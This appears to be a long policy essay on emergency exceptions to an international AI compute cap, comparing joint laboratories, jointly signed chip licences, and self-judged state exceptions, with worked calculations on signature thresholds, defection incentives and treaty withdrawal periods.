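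Forethought defends its security plan by pointing out that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This offers little reassurance about foreign governments, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A spy in one capital would then get only a useless fragment. The weights would be more exposed while the model was running, and the laboratory would have to run it in a crisis.

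Defenders can fairly say that one guarded site is easier to protect than many competing companies. Bengio's network gives up part of this advantage because, if the laboratories share their progress, a thief only needs to break into the least secure one.

### Power over the members

An institution with the world's best AI might become stronger than the governments that created it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, raises a milder form of this concern, noting that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any one member. He compares conditions that states might set for relaxing a compute limit, and rates the creation of such a project medium on accuracy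 (whether meeting the condition would show that the risks had fallen), high on verifiability, and low on both precedent and preserving sovereignty. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could also keep the limit in force by staying out.

The low ratings also apply to an emergency exception, though Finke was not assessing one. A state that accepts the cap and relies on the laboratory must depend on other governments when its own people are in danger. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, avoids this by having no single global regulator. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did.

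Supporters of a joint laboratory have several replies. Miotti and Wasil say it would bring dangerous AI, which companies now compete to develop, under democratic oversight. Bengio would forbid his laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. The Intelsat plan relies more on physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, partly to stop the United States from seizing the project. Such controls protect better than a promise, but if each leader could use the switches alone, any one of nine governments could shut the laboratory down during an emergency.

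Forethought argues that Intelsat proves states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Hausenloy and colleagues cite as precedents CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER, whose members control equipment that nobody else has. But other countries don't copy ITER because it costs too much, while MAGIC would need a worldwide ban on something that many companies can already do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research.

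That kind of cooperation has precedents. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for verifying a limit on nuclear tests, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts. They were still rivals, and neither had to hand over its weapons programme. Finke's low ratings might also matter less if governments became frightened enough, because he expects states that believe strongly in the risk to give less weight to sovereignty and precedent, as they did when they accepted international inspections of nuclear facilities.

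### Whom the laboratory would defend

Members can agree most easily on fighting a virus or a rogue AI. A vaccine design is easy to share, and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. The laboratory might still have to decide whose request to handle first, but helping one country would not usually harm another.

Membership is harder to settle. Bengio wants democracies to run the network because he thinks authoritarian governments make less safe decisions and care more about keeping power. He would share some safety methods with all countries and link the umbrella organisation to a global body such as the United Nations. But China would have little reason to cap its own AI while a group of democracies secretly built better AI, even if they firmly promised not to use it for military advantage. Admitting China, as MAGIC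 would, makes the cap easier for it to accept but gives its government some of the power that Bengio wants democracies to hold.

A jointly run laboratory does not work well when one state attacks another. If both are members, the laboratory must take sides or do nothing. If only the victim is a member, the laboratory could help it, but other governments would have reason to see the laboratory as a military alliance. Bengio proposes limiting the laboratory's mission to countering rogue AI. That makes it more acceptable to everyone, but a government under attack from another state would still need permission to exceed the cap on its own chips.

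## The case for exceptions approved jointly, one at a time

Under a third position, the health ministry, or a government under attack, could exceed the cap on its own chips only if other governments agreed to that particular run. The ministry would apply to the approvers, the states or blocs whose cryptographic signatures the chips require. If enough of them signed, the chips would continue up to a new limit. No state could approve its own exception alone. Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules.

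### What the MIRI draft would permit

The MIRI draft has no clause written for this purpose, but three of its provisions come close. One lets the technical body authorise carve-outs, including medical ones above 10^24 FLOP, subject to an American or Chinese veto. This is weaker than requiring both countries to consent. The United States and China, the first members of the draft's Executive Council, must both agree before the council itself acts, but a decision by the technical body stands unless one of them objects. A medical carve-out could therefore take effect while one of the two governments was still deciding. Another published version of the treaty text instead requires a two-thirds vote of the council for each carve-out. On a council of two, both members would have to agree, but on a larger council no single member could block a carve-out.

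The second provision is the director-general's power to change a FLOP threshold for thirty days without the council's approval. It is unclear from the wording whether this includes raising the threshold. But in their commentary on revisions, Scher and colleagues call the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax thresholds, because relaxing them requires consensus on the council. A director-general who could raise a threshold alone would bypass that consensus long enough for the ministry to finish. The drafters could remove the doubt by letting the director-general lower a threshold alone but not raise one.

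The draft's rule on violations is the closest fit. A state that discovers a training run above the threshold must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The drafters presumably had cheats in mind, but the ministry also has a stopped run and needs a decision on whether it may continue. Unlike a higher threshold, this approval would apply to one run only. The rule sets no deadline for the decision, though other parts of the draft do set deadlines. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and it must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call. The ministry would need a similar deadline for the technical body's decision.

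By contrast, the draft's rule on moving chips in an emergency lets the owner act first and report afterwards, and the technical body then checks that the move happened as described. That is reasonable for chips, because inspectors can count them at the new site. The same approach would work poorly for training, since a state could copy the finished model before anyone examined the request.

### How a chip would recognise a joint decision

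Under the MIRI draft, human inspectors would carry out these decisions at first. FlexHEG hardware could carry them out by checking digital signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the proposed update. It then tests the attached signatures against the signers' public keys, ignoring any from an unknown or repeated signer. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures from the *n* authorised signers. If *k* equals *n*, every approver has to sign.

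Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a rule that a few major states or blocs must approve changes unanimously. Any approver can then stop a change that merely serves the others' political goals. They expect major states to insist on this rule, because a group able to outvote one of them could, for example, slow down the type of chip that state relies on. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. If votes are weighted and a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. For a change that needs seven votes out of ten, the state must hold at least four.

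When every approver must agree, the one most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules become, as Aarne and Petrie point out, because nobody can tighten them without its signature. The most cautious approver decides whether an exception is granted. Requiring unanimity therefore tends to preserve the cap already in force, which makes the agreement stable but slow to respond to an emergency.

The parties could require more approvals for some decisions than for others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. A FLOP cap is such a parameter. With five approvers, the parties might agree that any four can permit a single run of up to 10^25 FLOP, while a larger one needs all five. Issuing this permission as a licence would be safer than issuing it as a firmware update, because an update can also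 change who must approve later updates. A hurried emergency update could therefore contain a permanent change that somebody missed.

### Expiry, extensions and the fallback rules

The expiry dates that keep chips up to date are also the only dependable way to end a permission early. Petrie and colleagues explain that the owner controls what information reaches a device and could block any command to stop. Approvers who changed their minds halfway through the ministry's run could therefore refuse to sign the next licence but could not recall one they had already signed.

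Because the rules expire, every chip under the agreement stops if the approvers cannot agree on the next update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the existing rules. But if all the approvers sign stricter rules after learning of a new risk, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules exist. If the ministry's higher cap had arrived as an ordinary update, a minority of approvers could extend it in the same way after the epidemic.

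Aarne and Petrie describe three remedies. The parties could require more signatures for an extension, though this would make it easier for a group to stall the whole system. Each chip could prove which version of the rules it is running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not secretly approve two conflicting versions, but this would need further research. For an emergency permission, the parties could forbid extensions. A ministry that needed more time would then apply again and need as many signatures as before.

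When a permission runs out, the chip could return to a baseline ruleset instead of locking completely. The baseline would always allow certain uses, such as running particular approved models or doing any computation on a small enough cluster. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. If the approvers were deadlocked, the ministry would lose its large training run but could still use approved models. However, nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent. Aarne and Petrie also think a baseline ruleset would be too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

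They also consider a regime that starts with very strict rules. After a major AI incident, governments might ban all work above a moderate FLOP threshold and then add exceptions for particular kinds of work. Owners would willingly install updates that gave them more freedom, so the chips would not need forced updates. But owners could also decline an update that repaired a security flaw or withdrew an exception. Optional updates would therefore suit a standing exception for something known to be safe, but an emergency exception would need its own expiry date.

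### Assembling a bounded permit

The approvers would want a permit that lets the ministry finish its model and do nothing else. Published designs contain most of the necessary parts, but none combines them into an emergency permit. The combination below is inferred from those designs, and its figures are invented.

Suppose the ministry borrows a data centre with 5,000 H100s and restarts its run there. At 40% utilisation and half precision, the chips together perform about 1.98 × 10^18 operations per second, so 3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 17.5 days. The earlier estimate of five weeks on 1,000 chips assumed a faster rate per chip.

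The permit would first identify the chips it covers. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, an allowance and a licence number. The chip checks that the licence is meant for it and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, counts down the allowance and halts when it reaches zero. The ministry's permit would list 5,000 identity numbers, so a copy would not work in any other data centre.

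Petrie measures his allowance in clock cycles because he wants only to switch chips on or off. His example of 10^15 cycles would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz. A permit to exceed a training cap should count operations instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows.

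The ministry's budget of 3 × 10^24 FLOP has to cover all 5,000 chips together. To track a shared budget like this, Petrie and Aarne would have each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data. A single running total would count some work twice if data went to another chip and came back. Even with a million contributing chips, the counts would take only about 30 megabytes.

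The permit would also name the workload. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse certain types of training unless one or more authorities had signed that specific run. The guarantee processors could check that the ministry was doing the approved work by comparing the chips' operations with a description submitted in advance and recomputing a random sample of the results. New data is harder to check. A developer could disguise the output of an earlier model as training data, so that the new model benefits from computation that nobody counted. Petrie and Aarne would either have an auditor vouch for the data or delay its use, possibly for months. In an outbreak, a delay of months would be too long, and some of the most useful data might come from patients who fell ill after the approvers had signed. The permit would therefore need an auditor who could approve data as it arrived.

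An expiry date 21 days after the start would leave about three and a half days for breakdowns. The date could not replace the budget, because in 21 days at full speed the same chips could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations at half precision, three times what the approvers had agreed to. But without a date, the ministry could save the permit for a later purpose. Petrie discusses similar stockpiling of ordinary licences and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

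The permit would also limit where the finished model can run. According to Petrie and colleagues, a device can encrypt the weights so that only a chosen recipient device can decrypt them, and a rule can forbid sending them to unprotected hardware. The ministry could then use its model on the chips named in the permit but could not give a usable copy to the army. The approvers could license this use for a few weeks at a time. Petrie and colleagues also describe permanent approvals for particular models, but warn that people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. The permit could set a date for erasing the weights, which goes beyond their proposal.

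Finally, the chips would keep a log. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing it locally and opening it only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay. They estimate that a full record of a chip's instructions might grow by ten kilobytes per second. At that rate, the ministry's run would produce about 15 gigabytes per chip and 76 terabytes in all, which a data centre could easily store.

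Even this permit would not control what people did with the model's answers. Designs for a treatment and a toxin might each fit in a small file, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware cannot verify who benefits from a computation. They also describe how a developer could evade a size limit by training several smaller models and combining them into one system. Approvers could miss this if they judged each request separately, so they would have to compare each request with earlier permits and with similar runs below the cap.

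### Agreeing on the procedure before a crisis

If the approvers argued for two weeks, the ministry would have its model after a month instead of 17.5 days. Doubling the number of chips would cut the computation to less than nine days but would not speed up the approval. In 2026, Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommended that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance so that decision-makers don't have to negotiate from scratch in an AI crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were politically prepared to adopt it.

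In that example, political agreement still took years even though a draft was ready. For an epidemic, the parties would need to adopt the permit procedure when they signed the compute limit. Chatham House says that an off-the-shelf agreement should have a fixed core, details that governments can adapt to the crisis, and established means of enforcement. The permit's fixed core could include the number of signatures required, the largest possible budget and the rules on weights. The ministry would fill in the chips, the dates and the disease. Before any outbreak, the approvers could review the ministry's training code, rehearse with harmless data and check that their signing keys work.

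Chatham House also wants governments to have emergency powers to demand data or temporarily restrict AI operations. These powers would take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic permission to train a larger model would be more dangerous, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but may not be able to recover a leaked model. Declaring an epidemic could instead trigger a deadline for the approvers to decide, though they would still need a way to tell whether the emergency was genuine. Chatham House expects consensus-based forums to be too slow in a crisis and recommends back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Approvers who disagreed about a permit could use one to settle its terms within hours.

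### How many signatures to require

Each additional required signature makes a permit harder to forge but also harder to obtain. In a simple model, five approvers each have a 90% chance of responding in time to a justified request and a 5% chance of losing their key to the same thief. All these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Enough approvers respond in time | A thief has enough keys |
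|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.0000003 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.00003 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.001 |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 0.23 |

The chance that all five approvers respond is 0.9^5, or 59%. Requiring only four also allows the five cases in which exactly one approver is missing, which adds 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1, or 33 percentage points, for a total of 92%. This removes four-fifths of the failures, while the risk of theft remains only 1 in 33,000. Requiring only three adds another seven points but makes a successful theft almost 40 times as likely. On these numbers, four looks like the best choice. It also fits Petrie's suggestion that perhaps two-thirds of the regulators should have to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough.

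If the chips instead required an American and a Chinese signature and no others, the same assumptions would give an 81% chance of a timely permit and a 1 in 400 chance of theft. Requiring four out of five signatures does better on both counts, but it denies the United States and China a veto over permits, which may be the one thing both would insist on.

The assumption of independence makes the larger groups look safer than they are. If all five approvers stored their keys in the same type of device, and there were a 1% chance that a thief knew how to break it, that risk alone would be much greater than the theft risk in any of the first three rows. The approvers should therefore use different types of device. If three signatures are enough and three of the five approvers are allies, they can exempt themselves without stealing a key and leave their two rivals bound by the cap. This seems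 a more likely way to capture the system than theft. The parties could guard against it by requiring at least one signature from each rival bloc, but that would give a veto to any bloc with only one approver.

The approvers could keep more control by releasing the budget in stages. Six equal parts of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would each last just under three days, and the approvers could check the log before signing for the next one. But if every part needs four signatures, the chance that all six arrive on time is 60%. Requiring four signatures for the first part and three for each later one would raise that chance to 88%. Someone with three stolen keys could then extend an approved run up to its full budget, but could not start a new run.

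### Vetoes and overrides

Approvers can also refuse deliberately, which a model of random delays does not capture. Aarne and Petrie worry that one approver could block the whole system by refusing to sign the next update until it got what it wanted. Refusing to sign the ministry's permit would stop only one run, but the ministry would have to negotiate while people died. An approver could demand the finished model or an unrelated trade concession.

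Aarne and Petrie also offer a defence of the veto. AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should need the consent of every major party. A veto could give weaker states leverage to obtain more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. An approver that withheld its signature until the ministry promised to share its vaccine might benefit the world. But an approver could use the same power just as well to obtain the trade concession, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on which conditions an approver may attach.

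Requiring four of five signatures would remove the single veto, although two approvers could still block a permit together. Silence could also be treated as consent. The alternative version of MIRI's treaty text does this for training runs below the ban threshold, where thirty days without a reply count as approval unless the agency asks for more time. A much shorter period could stop an approver from stalling in an emergency, but not from openly refusing.

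The parties might therefore add an override that, for instance, accepts three signatures if four have not arrived within 72 hours. Any thief with three keys would then only have to wait three days, so the four-signature rule would offer little protection. An attacker could also trigger the override by cutting communications with two of the approvers. An override is safer if it grants much less than a normal permit. It might notify every approver immediately and release 3 × 10^23 FLOP at a time, enough to keep the ministry's 5,000 chips working for about 42 hours. A short delay would then not stop the work, but if the override could be used only once, two approvers determined to block the run could still do so.

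The case for joint approval is weakest when one of the approvers is the threat. Governments may disagree over the terms of a permit for vaccine research, but few would want the virus to spread. A government defending itself against another state, however, might have to ask its attacker for approval, and its application would reveal what it was building. The parties could deny a vote to any state the applicant accused, but then an applicant could exclude a rival by accusing it falsely. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then blocks any change to the rules that bind everyone else. They think the mere possibility could make chip-enforced rules unacceptable to many key states.

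## The case for letting each state exceed the limit on its own judgement

A government under attack is unlikely to wait for its attacker to approve its use of more compute. Some governments might therefore refuse to join an agreement unless they could decide for themselves when an emergency justified exceeding the limit. A state using such an exception would notify the other parties and might have to defend its decision afterwards, but it would not need their consent.

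Published plans for compute limits rarely let a state exceed the limit on its own judgement, yet their designers concede much of the argument for doing so. Scher and colleagues admit that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it thinks its security requires. They mean action against another party's AI project, but the same holds for a state that wants more computation for its own defence. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out before they sign. If the agreement leaves them too little freedom, they are more likely to break it. On this view, a self-judged exception legalises what a frightened government would do anyway, and the other parties are better off if that government declares its action openly than if it breaks the limit in secret.

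### When one state breaks its own locks

Self-judgement looks most attractive when the limit stops working for only one state. Aarne and Petrie describe how, under a ruleset agreement, one state could secretly search for a weakness in the guarantee processors. Opening each enclosure by hand would be slow, and other states might notice, but a flaw in the firmware could let it free a very large number of chips at once. It could then train whatever it likes while its rivals' chips still stop at the cap. When the rivals found out, they would want to lift the cap on their own chips, but under a unanimity rule they would need a signature that the cheat would refuse to give.

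The cheating state could also refuse to sign the next routine update. Extending the old rules would keep its rivals' chips running, but only under the old cap.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a cheating state frees 100,000 H100s from it. At 40% utilisation, these chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in 29 days. If the chips' rules last three months, the state could complete three such runs before the next update. Aarne and Petrie fear that other states would take drastic action to stop the cheating state from gaining a permanent lead.

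If every state held a key that released its own chips, a cheating state could not use its veto to hold back its rivals, because they could release their chips as soon as they detected the breach. But the locks would no longer restrain any state that wanted to leave the agreement. Without such a key, a state normally has to leave slowly, by building up a stock of unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. One compromise, which they do not discuss, is a key that starts to work a week after a state publicly announces that it will use it. Other states would have some warning but no veto. The health ministry could probably tolerate a week's delay, but a government under attack might not.

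### Why verification may hold up better

Under a verification agreement, every state can already exceed the limit, because the chips don't block anything. Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset. Any party could break it in an afternoon, but once the others detected the breach, they could drop the limit immediately too, so the first state to cheat would gain only a short lead. Under a ruleset, a cheating state may have spent years learning to defeat the locks before its rivals start.

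The drawback is that a verification agreement can collapse suddenly. The parties would still own huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for whatever the agreement had forbidden, including training without safety measures.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a case in which a ruleset would be more stable than letting each state exceed the limit on its own judgement. If a brief breach could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage, other states could not respond in time, and only chips that blocked the computation would help. With checks in nearly real time, the decisive step would have to be finished within perhaps a few hours to precede a response, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. That still looks right for a large training run from scratch, since even 100,000 H100s need a month to reach 10^26 FLOP. Post-training is more worrying,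 since the same chips could put 10^23 FLOP into adapting an existing model in about 42 minutes.

### A model of the decision to defect

To compare the two kinds of agreement, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects a breach, both race without limits. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Value to a state |
|---|---|
| Both sides keep the agreement | 1 |
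| It wins the race | *W* |
| It loses the race | 0 |
| The race ends in catastrophe for both | 0 |

Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. That state expects *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, while its rival expects *W* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*). Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so breaking it does not pay as long as

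*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power (*W* = 1.5), and that a race might carry a 10% risk of catastrophe (*d* = 0.1). Then *W* × (1 − *d*) is 1.35, and cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if the state's chance of winning, *p*, is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state with a 60% chance of winning expects 0.81 from cheating, compared with 1 from keeping the agreement, so it should keep it. At 80% it expects 1.08 from cheating and should break the agreement.

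Quick detection keeps *p* near 0.5 under a verification agreement. If a secret flaw in the locks raised it to 0.85 under a ruleset, the same state would cheat. The danger of a sudden collapse works the other way. If it doubled the risk of catastrophe to 20%, cheating would pay only above 0.83, so the agreement would be less likely to fail but its failure would be worse. When the risk is high enough, cheating does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. Setting *p* to 1 gives the condition *d* > 1 − 1/*W*, which is one in three when *W* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as *d* > 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality.)

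The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If victory is worth twice the status quo and the risk is still 10%, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also assumes that defeat by a human rival is as bad as extinction, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the original threshold of 0.74 would fall to 0.68. The model also doesn't allow for small violations, such as refusing one inspection, or for a state that is far enough ahead to slow down and make its own work safer.

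It also leaves out emergencies, but they are easy to add. Suppose that during an epidemic, keeping to the cap is worth only 0.7 to the affected state, and that breaking the agreement would solve the problem. The state would then break the agreement if its chance of winning the race, *p*, were above 0.52. An exception that raised the value of staying to 0.95 would bring that threshold back up to about 0.70, so a usable exception can help keep states in an agreement. But a state that judges for itself when the exception applies could also use it to build a head start legally, which would raise *p* and undo some of the benefit.

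### Legal grounds for breaking the limit

States already have several legal ways to escape a treaty obligation. The most familiar is the "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause, which the MIRI draft takes from older arms treaties. Each state judges for itself whether events concerning the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. A rival's secret AI project would clearly concern that subject. A government citing an epidemic would have to argue that the epidemic was connected to the treaty because the compute limit blocked research into a treatment.

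Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause generally needs the consent of all the others to leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 of the Convention also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state that meets this test may instead suspend the treaty, which is closer to an emergency exception.

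Finke gives one likely scenario for Article 62, in which an outsider gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But anyone drafting a compute limit would worry about outsiders from the start, so it would be hard to claim later that one was unforeseen. It would be hard to claim this about an ordinary epidemic too. The Convention's procedure is also slow. A state must give at least three months' notice before it acts, except in cases of special urgency, and if another party objects, the two must seek a settlement.

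The plea of necessity comes from customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. It excuses a breach without ending the treaty, so the obligation applies again once the danger passes. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other parties or of the world as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the situation or if the treaty excludes the plea.

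These conditions are strict. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia and pleaded environmental necessity, the International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that international law allows such a plea. It rejected Hungary's use of it because Hungary had other ways to deal with the risks and had helped to bring the situation about. The Court also said that the state making the plea is not the only judge of whether it meets the conditions. The health ministry would have a good case that the peril is grave, but its plea would fail if a smaller model or another country's laboratory could do the job. A government that had made no preparations might also fail because it had contributed to its own emergency. The plea would also fail if the forbidden run endangered everyone, however badly the state needed it.

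Lawful self-defence against an armed attack can also excuse a state from some of its obligations to the attacker. It does not excuse breaking a rule that the parties meant to apply even in war, and a limit intended to prevent human extinction would probably be such a rule. The parties could settle the matter by stating in the text that the limit applies in war.

All these arguments work only on people. Under a ruleset, the ministry's chips would stay stopped however good its lawyers were.

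### How long it takes to leave

| Agreement or proposal | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's recommendation for a compute limit | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| MIRI draft | 12 months, with removal or disabling of large chip clusters |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, extended during armed conflict |

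Finke derives a four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has enough chips for a run at the compute limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories should have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that state. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months. Finke chose the shorter period, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

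The calculation assumes that the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. It gives the wrong answer for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because an outsider with 1,000 H100s in an existing building could reach that cap in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. Finke also recommends having no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, partly because states have quarrelled over such clauses in earlier treaties.

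Scher and colleagues want the notice period to protect the states that remain. During the 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems. They also suggest stronger barriers. The United States and China could each install permanent off switches in the other's clusters, or the parties could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew. A state that had accepted such a switch could hardly exceed the limit on its own judgement.

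All these periods are much too long for the ministry. Its run would take 17.5 days on 5,000 H100s, so it could complete the run almost seven times in Finke's four months and about 21 times in MIRI's year. If cases kept doubling every week, 100 cases on the day of the notice would become 13 million after 17 weeks. Under the MIRI draft, the government would then have to wait another eight months, and by the end it would have lost the chips as well. Even with a much shorter notice period, withdrawal could not replace an emergency exception, because the ministry wants to exceed the cap once and leaving would end the whole agreement for its country.

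Under the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, a state that has given notice of withdrawal remains bound if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, and stays bound until the conflict is over. A defensive exception needs the opposite rule. Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty. Those states have other reasons for refusing, but their refusal suggests that governments with powerful weapons would not readily accept an AI agreement that bound them during a conflict.

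### Two governments that left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, saying the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cites the spread of weapons of mass destruction since 1972 and several states' development of long-range missiles. These events had unfolded over many years, and the United States did not need anyone to agree that they were extraordinary.

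The United States lost little by giving six months' notice, because it was not trying to stop an attack that had already begun. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Bush's *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002) described developing and deploying the defences as the task ahead. Russia reacted mildly. President Vladimir Putin said the decision did not threaten Russia's security, according to the White House's *U.S. Welcomes Russia's Response to Decision on ABM Treaty* (2001). It is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government reacting as mildly to a rival's unlimited AI training.

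North Korea used a very similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It gave notice in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It withdrew in 2003, complaining of hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Finke reports that many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and that some, including the United States, consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. In 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

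Both governments claimed that their security was at stake, and each judged its own reasons sufficient. The clause's wording did not distinguish justified withdrawals from unjustified ones. The 1993 episode suggests that a notice period can be useful, since it gave North Korea time to change its mind. But other states had about three years between the second withdrawal and the first test, and still failed to prevent the test. A state with 100,000 chips that left a compute limit could finish training a very large model in a month.

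### Whether any limit would remain

An opponent of self-judged exceptions would say that if each party may suspend a rule whenever it likes, the rule binds only parties that would have obeyed it anyway. Finke's ratings partly support this. Finke rates an extraordinary-events clause, as a basis for relaxing a compute limit, high on preserving sovereignty but low on accuracy and verifiability, because a state can invoke it whether or not the danger is real.

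One state's defensive claim also tends to prompt another's. Suppose a state announces that it needs a model ten times larger than the cap allows to protect its networks. Its rival cannot tell whether the model is for defence or attack, and the same model might do both. The rival therefore invokes its own exception and cites the first state's model as the threat. By then both claims may be sincere, and neither state wants to be the first to return to the cap.

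Even a low rate of claims could start this. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of invoking the exception in any given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 41% in the first year and 93% within five years. The figures are invented, but they show why every party would have to be very restrained for a long time.

States have been restrained about withdrawing from treaties. North Korea is the only one of about 190 parties to have used the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has used the similar clause in the Biological Weapons Convention. But states would probably use an exception more often than they withdraw, because withdrawing gives up a treaty's benefits and alarms neighbours, while a state using an exception can stay in and still benefit from the restraint of others. The self-judged exceptions in trade and whaling agreements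 are therefore a closer comparison.

The parties could cap the exception. Any state could, for example, declare an emergency and train up to 10^25 FLOP in a monitored data centre. The binding limit would then be 10^25, and any state that went above 10^24 would have to explain why in public. That would give the health ministry more than three times what it needs. But a government that feared defeat would have little reason to stop at the cap if its enemy had exceeded it, so the arrangement works worst for self-defence, the main reason for letting states judge for themselves.

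## Would a pandemic response need computation above the limit?

If no emergency would require an exception, governments don't need to decide who may grant one. The health ministry's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is a hypothetical example, a third larger than the training run for Evo 2, which appears to be the largest published for a biological model. Most of scientists' computing in an epidemic involves no AI training on that scale, and much of it involves no AI.

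### What each task requires

A training cap does not restrict running a finished model or doing ordinary scientific computing, such as simulating how the atoms in a protein move.

| Task | Usual kind of computing | Would a training cap of 10^24 FLOP stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing virus genomes | Ordinary computing, running existing models | No |
| Predicting protein structures | Running existing models, simulation | No |
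| Designing vaccines and drugs | Simulation, running models, adapting them or training small ones | Only if it needs a new, very large model |
| Forecasting the epidemic | Simulation and statistics | No |
| Analysing clinical trials | Statistics | No |

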